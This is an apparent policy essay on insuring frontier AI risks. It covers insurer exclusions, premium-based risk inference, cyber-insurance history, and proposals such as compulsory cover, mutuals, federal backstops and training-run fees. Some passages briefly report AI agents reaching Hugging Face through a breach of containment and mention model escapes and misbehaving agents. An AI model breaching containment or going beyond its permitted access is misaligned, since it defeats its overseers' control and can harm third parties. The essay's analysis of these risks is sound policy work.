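Trout estimates, based on conversations with insurers, that a few might cover a leading developer's catastrophic risks up to a few hundred million dollars, for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber policies. He expects no offers much above $500 million. From the 6% to 10% rates, a regulator might conclude that insurers expect a disaster every ten to seventeen years.

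The price alone does not show how likely the insurer thinks a disaster is. Suppose the limit is $300 million and the premium is 8% of that, or $24 million. If the insurer sets aside $300 million of capital for this policy alone and its shareholders want an 8% return, that return takes up the whole premium, so the insurer must think a disaster almost impossible. If the same capital also backs unrelated risks and only a quarter of it counts against this policy, the return takes up $6 million. The remaining $18 million would match a 6% yearly chance of paying the full limit.

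A regulator could learn more by asking for quotes on different terms. If the price drops steeply once the insurer has tested the model, the main obstacle was ignorance of the risk. If it drops when the policy excludes failures that would also hit other customers, the obstacle was accumulation. If the price stays high for a small policy on a well-tested model whose failures would affect only one company, the insurer probably expects heavy losses. A low coverage limit is weaker evidence, because insurers entering any new market tend to start small and wait for claims. Whether the limit later rises with experience is more informative.

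The cover now sold to businesses that use AI is little evidence that insurers consider AI too dangerous to insure. Specialist insurers will cover an AI agent's mistakes up to $50 million but exclude large outages at model developers, as insurers worried about many simultaneous claims would. Leung and colleagues conclude that insurers are sorting AI risks by type, and that the market as a whole is not simply growing or shrinking.

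Berkley's exclusion applies to one company's isolated mistake as well as to a fault that thousands share, so accumulation cannot explain it. Lack of information explains it better. CSIS quotes a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's market, whose answers mostly rested on "views and opinions rather than data" because insurers rarely learn how their customers use AI. Many insurers have not refused to cover AI, and *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a divided market with no clear standard. Weak demand may also explain some of the missing cover. Neil Kessler, who runs the insurance distributor CRC Specialty, thinks companies may not buy AI insurance until real losses occur (Snape, 2026, *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance*).

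Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", because older policies already cover some AI liability and specialist cover will grow as cyber insurance did. They are probably right about most deployers. For developers' largest risks, nobody can yet rule out any of the three reasons. No developer has caused a disaster on that scale, and insurers would learn little from a few more years without one, since they might expect such an event once a century.

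### Whether losing cover stops a company

Gregory Allen argues in the CSIS paper that for many and perhaps most American businesses, an activity they cannot insure is "effectively prohibited". His main example is Iranian oil. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying it. Nearly all major oil ports turn away ships without that insurance, so shipowners stopped taking the cargo and Iran's exports fell sharply.

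Iran still exported some oil because Japan's government guaranteed tankers bound for its own ports and India accepted insurance that Iran arranged. Sanctions on banks and a European embargo also reduced exports, so insurance accounts for only part of the fall. It mattered as much as it did because ports checked every ship for insurance. Trout (2026) notes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that lenders played a similar role in stalling building projects after September 11.

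Companies that use AI seldom face such a check. The tankers had no liability cover, but a retailer with an AI exclusion is still insured for accidents such as slips on wet floors. It can still show its customers an insurance certificate, which usually lists policies and limits but not exclusions. The retailer may not know about the gap either. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) tells insurance brokers that most of their clients have not checked their cover. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports the view of Erin Kenneally, whose company hopes to sell underwriters evidence about AI risk, that many businesses have lost AI cover without knowing it. If she is right, the exclusions have not deterred those businesses from using AI.

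Other companies knowingly carry on without insurance. Bendix made asbestos brakes for fourteen years after it lost its cover, and most small businesses use computers without cyber insurance. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 insurers had no duty to defend Meta against thousands of claims over social media addiction, and Meta still runs its platforms. Allen himself reports that large companies accept a large risk from AI developers, under terms they would refuse from any other supplier, because otherwise they could not use the best models.

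Allen expects widespread exclusions to "undoubtedly" slow AI adoption, but he offers no measurements. *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026) cites a McKinsey figure that 88% of organizations use AI regularly. That survey dates from 2025, before the standard exclusions took effect, so it cannot show whether they slowed adoption. The renewals of January 1, 2027 should provide a better test. States have approved the exclusions at different times, so researchers could compare AI use at similar companies in states that approved them early and late. Comparing companies with and without the exclusions would be less reliable, because insurers may attach them mainly to the heaviest AI users.

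Allen's claim is most likely to hold where someone demands proof of the specific cover that is missing. A hospital might require its doctors' malpractice policies to cover AI tools, or a property owner might put the same condition in a building contract. Small organizations that deal with such customers could lose their business quickly, like the birth center that closed during the crisis of the 1980s.

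### Who bears the loss

If a clinic stops using an AI tool that reads scans because its insurance excludes the tool, the developer loses a customer and the clinic avoids claims over tumors the tool would have missed. But some patients will have tumors that the tool would have found and a doctor will miss. Those patients will never know to complain, so neither the insurer nor the clinic has a financial reason to count them.

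If the clinic keeps the tool without insurance, whether an injured patient can collect damages from it depends on its size. A hospital group can pay, with its owners or its other services bearing the cost. A small clinic may go bankrupt and leave the patient to pursue the developer, like the man injured by the paint solvent. Over time this favors large deployers, which can absorb an occasional judgment that could bankrupt a small competitor using the same tool.

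Victims do worst when a small company does not notice the exclusion in its policy. Such a company neither avoids the risk nor saves money for claims, because it learns that it has no cover only after it has injured someone.

### What insurers might have prevented

Insurers have sometimes made dangerous activities safer. Fire insurers promoted brick construction in eighteenth-century Philadelphia, and car insurers paid for crash tests and lobbied for compulsory airbags, as Trout recounts. In 1896 fire underwriters founded the association that still drafts American fire codes. State and local governments usually adopt such codes, according to CSIS, partly because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces them. After states made employers responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926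 and 1945, though better machinery must account for some of that fall.

These insurers acted out of self-interest, because once an insurer has sold a policy, every accident it prevents saves it money. But insurance can also make customers careless. Suppose a company could spend $40,000 a year testing its chatbot, and the tests would cut its expected claims from $80,000 to $30,000.

| The company | What testing saves it each year | Does it test? |
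|---|---|---|
| Has no insurance and can pay every claim | $50,000 | Yes |
| Has no insurance and can pay only a tenth of each claim | $5,000 | No |
| Has insurance priced by its revenue | Nothing | No |
| Has insurance priced by its safety | Up to $50,000 | Yes, if the discount is more than $40,000 |

A company that can pay for the harm it causes may become more careful after losing an insurer that never checked its safety, because it would then bear the losses itself. A judgment-proof company, one that cannot pay its victims, would test its systems only if an insurer rewarded or required testing, so insurers' oversight of these companies is the most valuable oversight that AI exclusions could remove.

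Trout generalizes this, arguing that insurance makes an activity safer only if companies were already taking too little care and insurers do enough to outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages. He finds that leading AI developers meet the first condition because they race each other for customers, share the benefits of safety research with their rivals, and may be overconfident. The second condition depends on how insurers and their customers are organized. Trout expects the most from a specialist insurer or a mutual that covers a few large customers against disasters, faces little competition, and operates under strict liability.

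Each condition has a practical reason. Inspecting one customer with a $500 million policy costs far less than inspecting 10,000 small ones, and Trout's industry contacts told him that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. If courts ask only whether a company was careless, the insurer can save money by hiring lawyers or hiding evidence. Under strict liability, it has fewer ways to save money other than preventing accidents. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Insurance seems to have reduced major oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but sometimes seems to have increased frequent, minor pollution.

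Insurers may also be able to judge the risk of disasters that have rarely happened. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear premiums that insurers expected about one serious accident in every 400 reactor-years. The latest government-commissioned report at the time had estimated one in 20,000, and a 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure closer. But premiums also pay for capital, so unless the study allowed for that, it may have overstated the accident rate insurers expected. Trout now works for AIUC, though he completed the research before joining.

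### The lesson of cyber insurance

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss expanding cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would discover which safeguards worked and charge less to companies that adopted them. The market grew, but *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that it did little for security. Most insurers set prices by revenue and industry (the third row of the table above). They assessed customers with long questionnaires, on which a company could truthfully report using multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) even if some of its old accounts lacked it. The jump in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 caught insurers unprepared.

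Cyber insurers also had reasons not to examine their customers' security more closely. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, describe brokers and customers who wanted quick assessments, and insurers who feared losing business to rivals that asked fewer questions. After a data breach, lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes kept details off the record so that plaintiffs could not use them, which reduced what the company might owe but did not make its computers safer. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do the same, except perhaps where accidents are frequent and visible, as with self-driving car crashes. They want governments to require audits, testing and incident reports without waiting for insurers.

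Allen accepts most of this history but draws a different lesson. He argues that cyber insurers could not reward safety because they had no way to verify customers' security, no pooled incident data and no common standard to audit against. Governments could help supply all three for AI. The nonprofit Fathom funded his paper and developed the model of licensed private verifiers that he recommends.

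Allen's reply addresses insurers' lack of information better than their lack of interest in it. If somebody else pays for an audit, an insurer no longer pays for findings that its rivals can use, which removes one reason for shallow checks. But customers could still prefer an insurer that ignores the audit, and the insurer could still save more by limiting lawsuits than by preventing harm. Allen would need to show that cyber insurers would have used better information if they had had it.

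Recent changes in cyber insurance partly support him. Trout reports that insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on certain compulsory safeguards, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' caution for the spread of multi-factor authentication. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) notes that insurers' advice improved as data accumulated, but also that regulators became more active after an attack on a major oil pipeline, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement insurers caused.

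Researchers could settle part of the dispute by checking whether companies that pass insurers' scans suffer fewer break-ins, and whether safer companies pay less than others of the same size and industry. A similar test will soon be possible for AI. AIUC insures only agents that pass its certification, with outside evaluations every quarter, so researchers could compare its customers' failures with those of similar companies that never sought a certificate. Insurers cannot simply reuse their cyber checklists for AI. Hinton reports that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents, though that figure depends heavily on which incidents one counts.

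Some of the disagreement would remain even with the same data, because the two sides have different insurers in mind. Schwarcz and Wolff describe many insurers competing for thousands of customers. Trout's best case is one specialist insuring a handful of developers, and he doubts that such an insurer would appear without government intervention. Trout also argues that even crude prices help, because a premium based on size rises as a developer deploys more widely. That would discourage excessive deployment, as he says, but would not encourage a developer to make any particular model safer, which is Schwarcz and Wolff's complaint.

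They come closest to agreement on latent harm. Trout concedes that insurers struggle with injuries that surface decades later, because higher premiums come too late to change what the company did, and the company may no longer exist. Underwriters may even set premiums too low and leave their successors to deal with the claims. Weil and Arnold (2025) add that insurance will probably not make companies pay for the harm they cause unless the law holds them liable. An insurer that expects few successful claims from depressed chatbot users has little reason to inspect the chatbot.

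## Proposals for losses that private insurers will not take

Trout's contacts in the insurance business don't expect insurers to offer a leading AI developer much more than $500 million in coverage, while the developers' possible losses run to many billions. Lawyers, political scientists and people in the insurance trade have proposed ways to close that gap. Their proposals address different obstacles, and a government could combine most of them.

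| Proposal | Obstacle it mainly addresses | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory liability insurance | Developers too poor to pay their victims | Insurers, up to the policy limit |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Harms too large for anyone to pay | The developer, before the disaster |
| Shared liability or a mutual | Insolvency, and insurers' lack of expertise | All the leading developers |
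| Layered federal backstop | Size and correlation | Insurers, then the industry, then taxpayers |
| Government insurance with risk-based fees | Size, correlation and missing prices | Taxpayers, after collecting fees |
| Pricing hypothetical disasters | Missing data | Nobody, since it produces only estimates |

### Making developers buy insurance

The Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio wants governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators do, according to CSIS. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil (2026), gives the fullest argument for compulsory insurance. Weil presents it as an alternative to the licensed private verifiers that Gregory Allen recommends in the CSIS paper. Developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers, and Weil expects them to shop for a lenient one, as banks did with credit rating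 agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer, by contrast, has to pay for the mistake if it approves a dangerous developer. The government would only need to set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers were solvent.

Allen replies that nobody supervised the rating agencies, whereas verifiers would need a public license and could not own shares in the companies they check. Weil doubts that a government unable to judge AI developers could judge their verifiers. The two plans overlap, because Weil would let an insurer hire an outside firm to do the testing. They still disagree about whether the tester should answer to the developer or to somebody who loses money when the test is wrong.

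Weil argues that the lack of claims data need not prevent this, because insurers covered satellite launches before any loss history existed. They could charge more where a developer's systems are hard to evaluate, and the developer could lower its premium by being more open. Policies would last a year, and a new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights would prompt a reassessment.

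Trout would apply the duty to insure to a few leading developers and to named catastrophes, such as failures of critical infrastructure, and set the minimum cover at about $2 billion. Insurers could not exclude those catastrophes, and a developer could not meet the duty through a captive insurer. He warns against the easier version, in which thousands of companies each buy perhaps $100 million of cover and insurers may add exclusions. Insurers would readily sell those policies, exclude the catastrophes, and spend little on inspection.

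A $2 billion policy would still add less than 2% to what victims could collect, because Anthropic has $131 billion of cash. The policy would also have to improve safety more through its conditions than through its price. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the policy pays in full, and that monitoring costing $200 million a year would cut the chance to 0.7%. Monitoring would reduce the insurer's expected cost by only $6 million a year, so the insurer could not afford a discount large enough to persuade the developer to start monitoring. It would have to make monitoring a condition of cover, which it can do only if the developer cannot go to a laxer rival. Trout wants a single insurer partly for this reason.

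Weil answers the problem of size by arguing that the same precautions prevent both small and large accidents. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through weak safeguards and a breach of containment, and he thinks the worst scenarios would begin the same way. This is plausible for model escapes and thefts, but less so for a slow harm such as depression among young chatbot users, which better containment would not prevent.

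Weil also argues that the system is working if a developer slows down because it cannot afford the premium. That would be true if premiums matched expected harm. In the example, the expected loss on the $2 billion policy is $20 million a year, and an 8% return on the capital behind it costs another $160 million. A small developer could be unable to afford the policy mainly because capital is expensive, even if its work did more good than harm. Trout suggests scaling the required cover to a developer's activity, which would reduce this problem.

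### Punitive damages for near misses

In 2024 Weil proposed a way to charge AI developers for the risk of disasters too large for them to pay for. When an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the developer took.

Suppose a developer's practices create a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of a $10 trillion disaster, for an expected harm of $100 million a year. The same practices create a 1-in-50 chance each year of a small accident that serves as a warning. If courts award $5 billion in punitive damages after each such accident, the developer's expected payments are also $100 million a year. Because this equals the expected harm, the developer has the right incentive to take precautions, even though it could never pay for the disaster itself.

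Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, makes four objections:

- Courts have never used punitive damages in this way, and doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process. If the accident above did $10 million of damage, the award would be 500 times as large. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times the damage or more would be acceptable.
- Some catastrophic risks may give no warning through smaller accidents.
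- Judges and juries would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If the jury thought it was one in a million, the award would fall from $5 billion to $500 million.
- The signal to developers would be so indirect that they might find good lawyers a better investment than safety.

The break-in at Hugging Face weakens the second objection, since it gave a court the kind of warning Weil had in mind. A statute could weaken the third by setting the method of calculation. The constitutional objection is harder to answer, because Congress cannot legislate around it. The proposal also gives developers a strong reason to hide near misses, which insurers and regulators badly need to know about. Courts could award higher damages for concealed accidents, but only if they are discovered.

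### Developers paying for one another

After a severe nuclear accident, every owner of a large American reactor must help compensate the victims. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would treat leading AI developers similarly, an approach its supporters call shared residual liability. If a developer with $20 billion caused $100 billion of harm, it would lose all of it, and four rivals might then owe $20 billion each. Victims would be paid in full, and the rivals would have a reason to watch one another before any harm occurred.

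The scheme does not relieve a careless developer, which still pays first. But its rivals might also be short of money when the bills arrived, because an AI disaster could cut the value of every developer at once, much as a reactor accident might close similar plants. Developers could also object to being liable for rivals whose models they have no right to inspect.

A mutual would give them that right. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, propose an insurer owned by the leading developers that would enforce safety standards, review its members' incidents and pool their safety research. They argue that courts are too slow for the job, and that most lawsuits end in settlements that lawyers write without any expert inquiry into what went wrong. Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani run AIUC, the AI insurer where Trout works. In Fortune (2025),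 Kvist predicted a $500 billion market for AI agent insurance by 2030. AIUC might win work from a mutual, but it could equally end up competing with one.

The strongest argument for a mutual is that the people who understand frontier models already work for the developers. Trout imagines that developers would lend engineers to the mutual, as happens in the nuclear industry, and that members would get back any premiums left over after claims. He thinks developers would need pressure from a legislature, which would first make the insurance compulsory, then threaten to force insurance companies to provide it jointly at a higher price if the developers did not form a mutual.

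A mutual gives its members little protection against correlated losses. Suppose five developers each have a 1% yearly chance of a $20 billion loss. If the losses are independent, two in the same year happen only about once in a thousand years, so a $20 billion fund protects all five, with each contributing only $4 billion. If all five rely on the same flawed safety method, they could fail together, and the fund would cover only a fifth of each loss. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist cite the fire mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752 as a model. Franklin's mutual could spread its risk over many houses, while an AI mutual might have five members. The 34 companies that founded ACE in 1985 also came from different industries.

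Members of the mutual might also agree on lax standards. Trout concedes that this could happen if developers are liable only for carelessness, because courts often judge carelessness by what the rest of the industry does. A single insurer could then save money by keeping the industry's standards low. Trout would prevent this with strict liability, so the mutual depends on a change in the law that would itself be controversial.

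### A federal backstop in layers

Government reinsurance can cover large, correlated losses because a government can borrow after a disaster and spread the cost over all taxpayers for decades. Allen proposes a version modeled on Price-Anderson, using figures from the July 2026 report by Trout and 36 co-authors, including researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers and their insurers would bear roughly the first $500 million, and an industry fund would pay the next tens of billions. The table assumes that the fund can raise $30 billion.

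| Loss from one event | First layer | Industry fund | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | nothing | nothing |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $9.5 billion | nothing |
| $200 billion | $500 million | $30 billion | $169.5 billion |

Allen prefers this order to the one in the terrorism program, which Trout and colleagues regard as a subsidy that has encouraged carelessness. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) also proposes compulsory private insurance, an industry pool and federal reinsurance, but would use the pool for frequent, smaller losses. Allen's arrangement gives developers more reason to worry about one another's rare disasters than Stetler's does.

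Allen acknowledges that the comparison with nuclear power has limits. Reactors are few, one agency licenses them all, and an accident damages the area around one site. A foundation model may be part of millions of business processes, run by tens of thousands of organizations that share no regulator. One company's mistake can therefore cause widespread losses, and somebody has to decide which of them count as the same event. Allen wants the statute to specify which kinds of model failure qualify, the minimum total loss, and which official certifies the event. Otherwise, he expects years of litigation like Merck's over NotPetya.

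These definitions would suit a model that stops working or attacks other computers on a particular day, but would exclude most latent harm. If a popular chatbot slowly made some of its users depressed, no official could name the date of the event, and the losses might never pass the minimum in any year. Congress could copy Price-Anderson's reserve for illnesses discovered later, but that reserve also starts with a visible accident.

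The main objection to a government backstop is Abraham and Sharkey's prediction that insurers will cope without help. Allen answers that if they are right, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. But a government guarantee has value even if it never pays out, because it could let developers buy cheaper insurance or take more risk, as critics say of the nuclear liability cap. Allen's better answer is that the government should collect incident data first and authorize the backstop only when it knows which losses private insurers cannot carry.

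Investors could take on part of the same layer. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI disasters and argues that they would push developers toward stricter safety standards. Capital markets are much larger than the insurance industry. But investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes seldom move the stock market, and an AI disaster might lower the value of the bonds and the investors' technology shares at the same time.

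### Government as insurer of last resort

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes that the government, rather than private insurers, cover the largest risks and charge developers a fee for each large training run. If experts thought a run of a certain size had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster, the fee would be $500 million. No insurer would need to hold $5 trillion of capital, so the fee would not include a return on that capital.

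The government would set the odds by surveying experts, including the developers. Trout would encourage honest answers with a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than the group predicted. If 30% of the experts choose "above 1 in 1,000" and the group had expected 15%, those who chose it receive a bonus. People who hold a view tend to expect more agreement with it than others do, so the honest answer scores best on average, provided most of the others are honest too.

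Developers would gain from understating the danger, so Trout would ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee, make sure that independent experts were a large majority, and fine anyone who colluded. The method rewards experts for reporting their beliefs honestly, but honest experts can all be wrong about something that has never happened.

A second difficulty is that the fee would do little to reward individual developers for taking care. Trout criticizes the old federal charges for nuclear cover because they depended only on a plant's power output, which gave operators no reward for running it carefully. But he recommends basing the AI fee on the computing power used in training, so two developers with equally large runs would pay about the same even if one took far more care. The fee would discourage large runs, and it would fall for everyone if safety research made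 such runs less dangerous.

Trout would spend the money on that research. Each developer benefits from safety research that others pay for, so all of them pay for too little. His remedy is quadratic financing, in which developers contribute to the projects they like and the government adds to each according to a formula. If the contributions are c₁, c₂ and so on, up to cₙ, the project receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

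Suppose four developers each give $1 million to a project. The square roots of their contributions, in millions of dollars, add up to 4, and 4 squared is 16, so the project receives $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If a single developer gives $4 million, the square root is 2, which squares back to 4, so the government adds nothing. The formula therefore directs public money to projects with wide support.

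The formula also corrects the shortfall exactly. With four equal contributors, each extra dollar from one of them adds about $4 to the project, so a developer will keep giving until another dollar of research is worth only 25 cents to it. That dollar is then worth $1 to the four developers together, which is what it costs. Without the government's money, each developer would stop when another dollar of research was worth $1 to itself and $4 to the group.

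The formula's obvious weakness is that companies could cheat. A developer that split its $4 million among four subsidiaries would turn it into $16 million. Five or six companies that know each other well could also agree to support one another's projects. Trout proposes defenses against both, but they require the government to investigate who is really paying, which is some of the work the formula was supposed to avoid.

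### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Every scheme above needs some estimate of how much a disaster would cost. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose getting one from insurers, as the Treasury already does for terrorism. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what they would have to pay. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Insurers work out their losses by type, then how much would fall within their deductibles and how much the government would owe. Answering has been compulsory since 2017 for all but small insurers, and at least 90% respond. In one modeled attack on nuclear plants, losses exceeded $240 billion.

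For AI, the Treasury might describe a faulty update to a leading model that corrupts payment records at thousands of companies. The exercise would give policymakers a figure for setting the layers of a backstop. Carpenter's group also expects it to suggest precautions that nobody would otherwise have considered. The whole terrorism program costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that analysts of AI risk cannot list the possible catastrophes, let alone assign probabilities to them, and tend to infer future dangers only from past ones, and that writing scenarios would fill in the list.

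Carpenter's group concedes that AI disasters could spread further and less predictably than a terrorist attack, so a single scenario would capture little. But they argue that the damage often takes a familiar form, so an insurer can estimate the cost of a pandemic or a power cut without knowing whether AI caused it. Insurers also often do not know which AI models their customers use, so their answers might be poor in the first year, but having to answer every year would force them to start asking their customers.

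The exercise estimates the size of a loss but not its probability, and an insurer needs both to set a price. Allen's proposed incident database would show how often failures happen, at least for ordinary failures. He would have the federal standards agency NIST run it on the model of the reporting system for American pilots, who file tens of thousands of reports a year because the system removes their names and gives them some protection from punishment. He would make reporting compulsory for severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Neither source would reveal a harm that users and developers had not yet noticed.

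### How a cap on liability affects care

Trout's 2024 paper on nuclear power recommends capping AI developers' liability, because insurance premiums would otherwise be unaffordable, and combining the cap with strict liability and compulsory insurance. The moral hazard objection is that a cap gives developers less reason to prevent losses above it. Trout replies that a company's assets already limit what it can pay, so a cap well above those assets, with insurance up to the cap, would make developers pay for more harm than they do now. He also thinks that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would reduce developers' activity without making them more careful.

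This was a good reply in 2024, but developers have since become far more valuable. In the earlier example, a developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of harm and can choose from three precautions. If the company is worth $1.75 trillion and has no cap, all three are worth buying. With a $200 billion cap, closer monitoring saves it $600 million a year and costs $200 million, so it still monitors. Outside testing also saves $600 million but costs $1 billion, and slower releases save $400 million but cost $1.5 billion, so it does neither. The cap leaves the developer no more careful than one with only $100 billion to lose. To improve on the current situation, a cap for the largest developers would have to be in the trillions, which no insurer could cover.

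The other schemes weaken the incentive to take care in different ways. Under compulsory insurance, the insurer bears the first losses, so it needs to leave the developer a share of them and inspect the developer's work. Members of a mutual pay only part of the cost of their own accidents, so it is important to charge careless members more. A federal backstop lets the industry ignore the largest losses unless the government recovers its money afterwards, as the terrorism program must after most attacks. Trout thinks the worst design is a compensation fund with a flat levy, such as the American fund for oil spills, which charges a fixed tax per barrel. Such a fund pays victims but does not reward care, so it needs strict regulation as well. The fee Trout himself proposes, based on computing power, is similar enough to a flat levy to raise the same concern.

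### Losses that nobody could compensate

According to Weil, COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and he accepts that no private pool could pay for an AI disaster of that size. A government could pay some of it. If AI caused human extinction, there would be no victims left to compensate and no government left to pay, and Trout notes that governments too are judgment-proof against such a risk. The case for any scheme to insure against extinction therefore rests entirely on prevention.

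Only payments due before the disaster can help, which leaves risk-based fees and punitive damages for near misses. If each of eight billion lives is valued at a modest $1 million, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would justify a fee of $8 billion for the training run that created the risk. If experts' estimates of that chance differed by a factor of a hundred, the right fee could be $80 million or $8 billion. A fee also lets any developer that pays it proceed. A government that considers the danger too high at any price would do better to forbid the run or require safeguards before it starts.

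### Law and policy at the end of 2026

The Trump administration has preferred liability to new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks were arguing that existing liability law would work better than new regulation. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the president's AI task force warned developers to report incidents immediately and repair the harm, or face unspecified consequences. Lawyers doubted that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws were strong enough. There are also few precedents on whether the developer or the user should pay when an agent misbehaves, which makes the liability hard for insurers to price.

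A month later, at a White House meeting on November 12, the task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability over cyber incidents for at least twelve months, so that AI companies would be more willing to report them. Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, describes this as a turnaround. The advice offers companies roughly the same bargain that pilots get, but it does not limit private lawsuits or bind the states. California sued OpenAI four days later. Whether the advice helps insurers will depend on whether they see the reports.

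No bill that Allen or Weil describes would make AI developers buy liability insurance. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. Weil says Congress could add an insurance requirement with one amendment. Connecticut will license up to five verifiers in a voluntary pilot from July 2027, and their approval will count as evidence in court. Illinois requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, which could supply some of the missing data.

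Other state bills would reduce the liability that insurance is meant to cover. Under an Ohio bill that was still in committee in August, courts would presume that a verified company was not liable for the risks its verifier had checked. An injured person could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or deception. A similar shield in California's SB 813 failed this year. If such laws passed, insurers would charge verified developers less, but partly because fewer victims could win lawsuits.

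The European Union has also retreated. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and prove that an AI system had harmed them, but it withdrew the proposal in July 2025. A revised Product Liability Directive remains and covers software sold after December 9, 2026. It counts medically recognized psychological injury as damage and allows up to 25 years for claims over latent injuries, instead of the usual ten. Andrea Bertolini, a law professor quoted by CSIS, thinks the revised directive keeps the limitations that made its 1985 predecessor largely ineffective. If he is wrong, insurers of companies that sell chatbots in Europe will have to price claims that could arrive many years later.

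On March 2, 2026, four Chinese government agencies issued 20 guidelines for expanding insurance for science and technology, with AI among the priority sectors. The guidelines call for a national system of risk reserves and name three pilot regions, around Beijing, Shanghai and the southern cities near Hong Kong. Allen reports that premiums for technology insurance in China grew about 44% in 2025, compared with about 7% for Chinese insurance as a whole. He sees the policy as a way to speed up AI adoption and contrasts it with the American exclusions. The AI product he describes, from the state-controlled insurer PICC, covers intellectual property infringement, misuse of people's likenesses and reputational damage. Insurers elsewhere already cover several of these losses, so selling more of this cover would not show that China can insure a failure across thousands of companies.
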